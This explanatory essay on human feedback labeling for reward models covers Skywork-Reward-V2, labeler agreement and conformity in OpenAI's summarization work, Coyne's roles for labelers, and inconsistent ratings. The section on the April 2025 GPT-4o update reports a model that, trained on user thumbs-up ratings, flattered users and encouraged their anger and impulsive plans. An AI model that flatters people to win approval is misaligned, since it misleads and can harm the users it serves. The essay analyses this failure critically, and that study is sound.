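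In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and trained on 26 million of them. People checked only a small part of the data, following a strict procedure in which they used a search engine to verify facts and had a language model run any code. Language models, given similar human-labeled examples, then labeled many more comparisons.

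The human labels also determined which comparisons the language models would label next. For each human-labeled item, the team checked the probability p that the current reward model gave to the human's choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the team retrieved eight similar comparisons for labeling. If p was higher, it retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, so an item with p = 0.9 led to one. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that batched collection would allow this kind of selection. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, the team stopped using human labelers, and its reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions.

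An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench, about as high as the best scores from NVIDIA's two 70-billion-parameter models. But the models started from different language models, so the comparison doesn't show what the extra data contributed. Liu and colleagues report that both dataset size and curation quality mattered in their own tests.

This method makes each human label more important. One mistaken label can cause the language models to mislabel every similar comparison, and the last stage selects comparisons partly by whether they match what the reward model has already learned. A bias among the human labelers could therefore spread to millions of machine labels and pass the filter. Liu and colleagues combined the answers of several language models to limit the bias of any one model, but that wouldn't correct a bias in the human examples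 given to all of them.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Companies with popular chatbots can get huge numbers of labels almost for free, because users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

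According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on most automatic tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

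The users' ratings measured precisely whether people liked the answers, but OpenAI wanted to know whether the answers were good for them, and more ratings would not have shown that. The testers had only a few vague impressions, but they knew the company's written standard for the model, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Testing the update on users had the same weakness as judging a summarizer with the labelers who trained it, since users who reward flattery in training will probably also like it in a test.

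The episode doesn't cleanly compare many ratings with a few careful judgments. OpenAI says that none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The ratings also weren't the only cause. The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

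We also know about these testers' doubts because the release went wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to tell how much weight a vague objection deserves. The company has since said it will block a release on such evidence even when users' ratings look good. It has also added tests for sycophancy, which it had been studying but not checking for before releases.

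## Whose judgment the labelers were trained to match

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. They considered a summary good if it faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary.

Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which showed that they had largely learned the researchers' standard, but not that the standard was right. If the researchers had cared too little about a poster's feelings, for example, labelers who learned from their choices would have done the same, and the agreement rate would have been just as high.

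Other people could have set the standard, including the Reddit users who wrote the posts and their reference summaries. These users had already decided what mattered in their posts, and labelers who preferred a model's summary were overruling them. The labelers may have been right to do so, since some reference summaries were poor, but all the published judgments came from OpenAI's labelers and researchers.

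### From 73% to 95%

Researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons when they judged alone, and on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have brought out their considered judgment. For example, one researcher might point out that a summary has mixed up two people, and the other might then change their mind. But people may instead have given way to a senior or more persistent colleague.

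A simple model shows that the two readings imply different accuracy at the same 95% agreement rate. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that researchers make mistakes independently. If each is right with probability r, two of them agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 73% when r is 84%. In the other 27% of comparisons, one is right and the other wrong. To raise agreement to 95%, discussion has to resolve disagreements in 22% of comparisons. If the person who is right always wins the argument, each researcher's accuracy rises to 95%. If the more stubborn person wins, and is right half the time, accuracy stays at 84%.

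Stiennon and colleagues don't give a sample size for the 95% or explain how they chose the comparisons they discussed. If they mostly discussed difficult ones, discussion settled an even larger share of their disagreements than the share used in the model.

Another finding supports the idea that the process improved people's judgment. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down their naive interpretations of the summaries, and these exposed ambiguities in the summaries. Nobody else's opinion was involved at that stage, so conformity can't explain this finding.

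One of the paper's sample posts shows how this can happen. A 20-year-old man is about to go on his first ever date, although he once had a girlfriend for three years without any real dating. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone who reads only that line could easily think he has just left a long relationship or is finally taking his partner out, but a reader who has just finished the post will probably understand what he meant and not notice the problem.

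Labelers also changed the researchers' minds. The researchers were surprised by how badly labelers had scored some reference summaries of news articles, but after reading the labelers' explanations, they concluded that treating the news highlights as reference summaries could be a mistake. The labelers were therefore not just repeating the researchers' opinions.

### The case for conformity

Labelers had more reason to conform than the researchers did. During training, the labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and had to agree with them often enough to keep the job.

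Critics of data labeling have described this kind of pressure for years. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), whose research included several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labeling companies, found that categories chosen by people higher up strongly shape and limit how labelers interpret what they see. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews to study three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. It concludes that instructions make the client's view of the world seem normal, and that workers who depend on the income come to obey those instructions.

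*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) describes how workers often assume that the client knows more than they do. When an item is ambiguous, they tend to judge it from the client's standpoint instead of resolving the ambiguity, often with little idea of what the labels are for. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), small groups of researchers and developers still write most categories and instructions, though some newer projects start from the workers' own expertise.

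If the critics are right, high agreement with researchers partly measures obedience. OpenAI's labelers could disagree through channels such as the labeling website and the chat room, but the researchers made the final decisions.

The critics' account may also help explain what went wrong in 2019, when labelers had little contact with the researchers. Labelers trying to guess what the client wanted would have looked for added information, the only fault the Reddit instructions named, and would not have found any in copied sentences. Closer contact puts more pressure on labelers to conform, but it also gives them a better idea of what the client is trying to achieve.

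A summary's accuracy can also be checked against its source, without relying on anyone's authority. The summary that listed Comfortis among the products that fleas resist is wrong whoever wrote the instructions, and a labeler who learns to catch such mistakes is learning to read carefully. Ziegler and colleagues could make this check when they counted accurate summaries in 2019, and anyone with the same texts could repeat the count.

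This reply works well for accuracy, but the 2020 instructions ranked clarity and capturing the essence of the post above accuracy. Researchers can test clarity by giving the summary to someone who hasn't seen the post. Essence is harder to test, because people can read the same post correctly and still disagree about what matters in it.

### Telling reflection from conformity

Three checks could help separate the two readings. The percentages in the table come from the model above.

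| Check | If discussion improved judgment | If it produced conformity |
|---|---|---|
| New judges, as careful as the researchers, make the same comparisons without hearing the discussion | They agree with the discussed verdicts about 80% of the time | They agree about 73% of the time, as they would with one researcher working alone |
| The same people judge the comparisons again weeks later, alone | They mostly keep the agreed verdict | They drift back toward their first choices |
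| Someone outside the discussion checks the reasons against the post | The reasons that changed people's minds are true | People often changed their choice for a false reason, or without giving one |

The check with new judges would need about 300 comparisons for a seven-point gap to be three times its standard error. The judges would have to come from outside the project, since people with the same training might make the same mistakes. InstructGPT's held-out labelers were new judges, but they evaluated a finished model, not verdicts the researchers had reached by discussion.

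Delayed judgments have a different weakness, because people may remember what the group decided. Researchers could reduce this by adding new comparisons that raise the same issue. Checking the reasons is the most direct of the three, but a true reason can still be trivial. The review of the news summaries was a small version of this check, because anyone can look in the articles for the omissions and additions the researchers found. But the researchers did the checking themselves, and only on cases where labelers had strongly preferred lead-3.

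### Asking for faults instead of a choice

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe a summary's problems instead of choosing the best summary, which would collect the labelers' reasons directly. Labelers could also suggest a correction, and they would be finished if they found nothing wrong.

Labelers split four to three on the summaries of the wedding-dress post. Summary A reports a doubt that the woman never expressed, and summary B leaves out the wedding. All seven labelers might have accepted both criticisms and disagreed only about which was worse. A forced choice records this as a nearly even split, while descriptions would record two faults that other people could check.

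Someone would still have to decide how serious each fault is before a reward model could give a summary a single score. But the researchers could make that decision once and write it down, instead of leaving it to each labeler. Other people could then see the rule and object to it.

The 2020 experiment with edited summaries partly tested the idea. In one summary about a crush, for example, an editor changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her". Labelers preferred the edited version 86% of the time without knowing which one had been edited, whereas two labelers agreed on only 72% of the comparisons in the training set. People seem to agree more readily that a correction is an improvement than about which of two flawed summaries is better. However, it is also easier to judge a deliberate improvement against the original than to judge between two samples from a model.

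Descriptions wouldn't remove the researchers' influence, because labelers who had trained with them would know which faults they cared about and look for those first. Omissions would also still be hard to judge, because every summary leaves something out and the labeler has to decide whether it was important.

### When people disagree about values

Stiennon and colleagues didn't think their method would suit every task. They call deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward", but say researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the "gold standard" for tasks where people might disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they say people from the groups affected should help define good behavior and work as labelers.

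OpenAI's labelers came from several countries. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino, and most had a degree. But hiring people from different backgrounds does little to diversify the standard they apply if they have to agree with the researchers to keep the job.

The problem became more serious with InstructGPT, whose prompts included controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues say the model follows the preferences of its labelers, the researchers and OpenAI's customers. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled borderline cases. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project these customers came from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees.

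Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They think it is impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences. They suggest training models that different groups can adapt to their own values, though they note that such a model could still affect people outside the group. They also suggest giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. That would require knowing where labelers disagreed, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labeled by only one person.

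### Extensions, evidence and authorities

The three roles for labelers that Coyne distinguishes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* can help sort out these arguments. Labelers who act as *extensions* of the designers make the choices the designers would make if they had time. For this role, designers should hire people who are likely to agree with them, and can overrule any label they think is wrong.

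Labelers can also provide *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community believes, which gives a designer who disagrees with them a reason to reconsider. Designers should look for people with relevant knowledge when the question is factual, and will usually want a representative group when it is about a community's views.

As *authorities*, labelers have a right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Removing labelers for disagreeing with the designers or with each other makes no sense in this role.

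The table applies this scheme to the projects. Coyne doesn't discuss the book project, so its place in the table is inferred from how OpenAI ran it.

| Project | Main role of labelers | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Extension | Scale's trusted labelers, not the researchers, supplied the answers to most test items |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Extension | Labelers' explanations changed the researchers' view of the news summaries |
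| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | Extension | Labelers could respond when a reviewer criticized their work |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Extension | The screening test also looked for people who could recognize offensive speech about particular groups |
| Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022 | Evidence | Researchers discussed difficult cases with the workers |

Coyne argues that mixing extension and evidence usually fails, because labelers can't follow two standards at once. The exception is when the designers themselves want to get some outside fact right, as with accuracy in summaries. The researchers wanted summaries to match the post, so if a labeler could show that a researcher had misread it, the researcher's answer should change. Agreement with researchers is then only a convenient substitute for checking the text.

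Coyne therefore recommends splitting labeling into separate questions, each with suitable labelers and checks. People with relevant knowledge could judge whether a medication dose is correct, while the company could choose the model's tone. A representative group could decide whether the model should take a position on a political controversy. For summaries, labelers could check accuracy against the post, and the intended readers could say what they need to know. In 2020, labelers scored accuracy, coverage and coherence separately for some evaluations, but OpenAI trained the reward model on labelers' overall choices between summaries.

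Asking about each quality separately would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts. Coyne doesn't settle that question, but points out that an overall choice already combines the qualities without anyone stating the weights.

Coyne also warns that companies can use labelers to avoid responsibility. A company might choose labelers who agree with it, then present their labels as the independent judgment of experts or the public. OpenAI avoids this in its papers by stating that its researchers set the standard.

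### Whether there is a judgment to match

All three roles depend on labelers having stable judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labelers often don't have them. They start from decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion on, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

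They looked for this in human feedback by searching two datasets for cases where the same person had rated very similar items. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Both use scales that run up to 100. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, or about 20%. In 44 of these, the person had rated exactly the same exchange twice, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause:

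| Likely cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 |
| A problem with the task, such as careless reading | 4 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 |

The table includes only inconsistent cases, so it can't show how common each cause is among ratings in general. The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with four fifths of them differing by less than 15.

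PluriHarms reports that 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. That figure is misleading because the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in 392 of the pairs, so those ratings should have differed. The other 281 pairs, in which both prompts meant the same thing, are a better test. Ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words.

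People who rated more consistently also scored prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent labelers make the overall verdict too lenient. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they are paying attention. Removing inconsistent labelers could therefore favor harsh labelers over careful ones, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether this filtering improves a reward model.

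They concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Many comparisons of summaries should be like that, for instance when only one summary gets the facts right. Labelers' preferences may be much less stable on a comparison like the one about wedding dresses.

Consistency tests also wouldn't have caught OpenAI's 2019 problem, because a labeler who always picks the copied sentences is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap, since their tests can't detect people who interpret a word like "helpful" differently but each apply their own interpretation consistently.

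Repeated comparisons would still have been useful in 2020. OpenAI already gave labelers some items from a shared pool, and could have shown each person a few of them again weeks later. If labelers contradicted their own earlier choices about as often as they contradicted each other, most of their disagreement would be noise. If they made the same choices again but disagreed with each other, they would be applying different standards, and researchers would have to decide whose to use.
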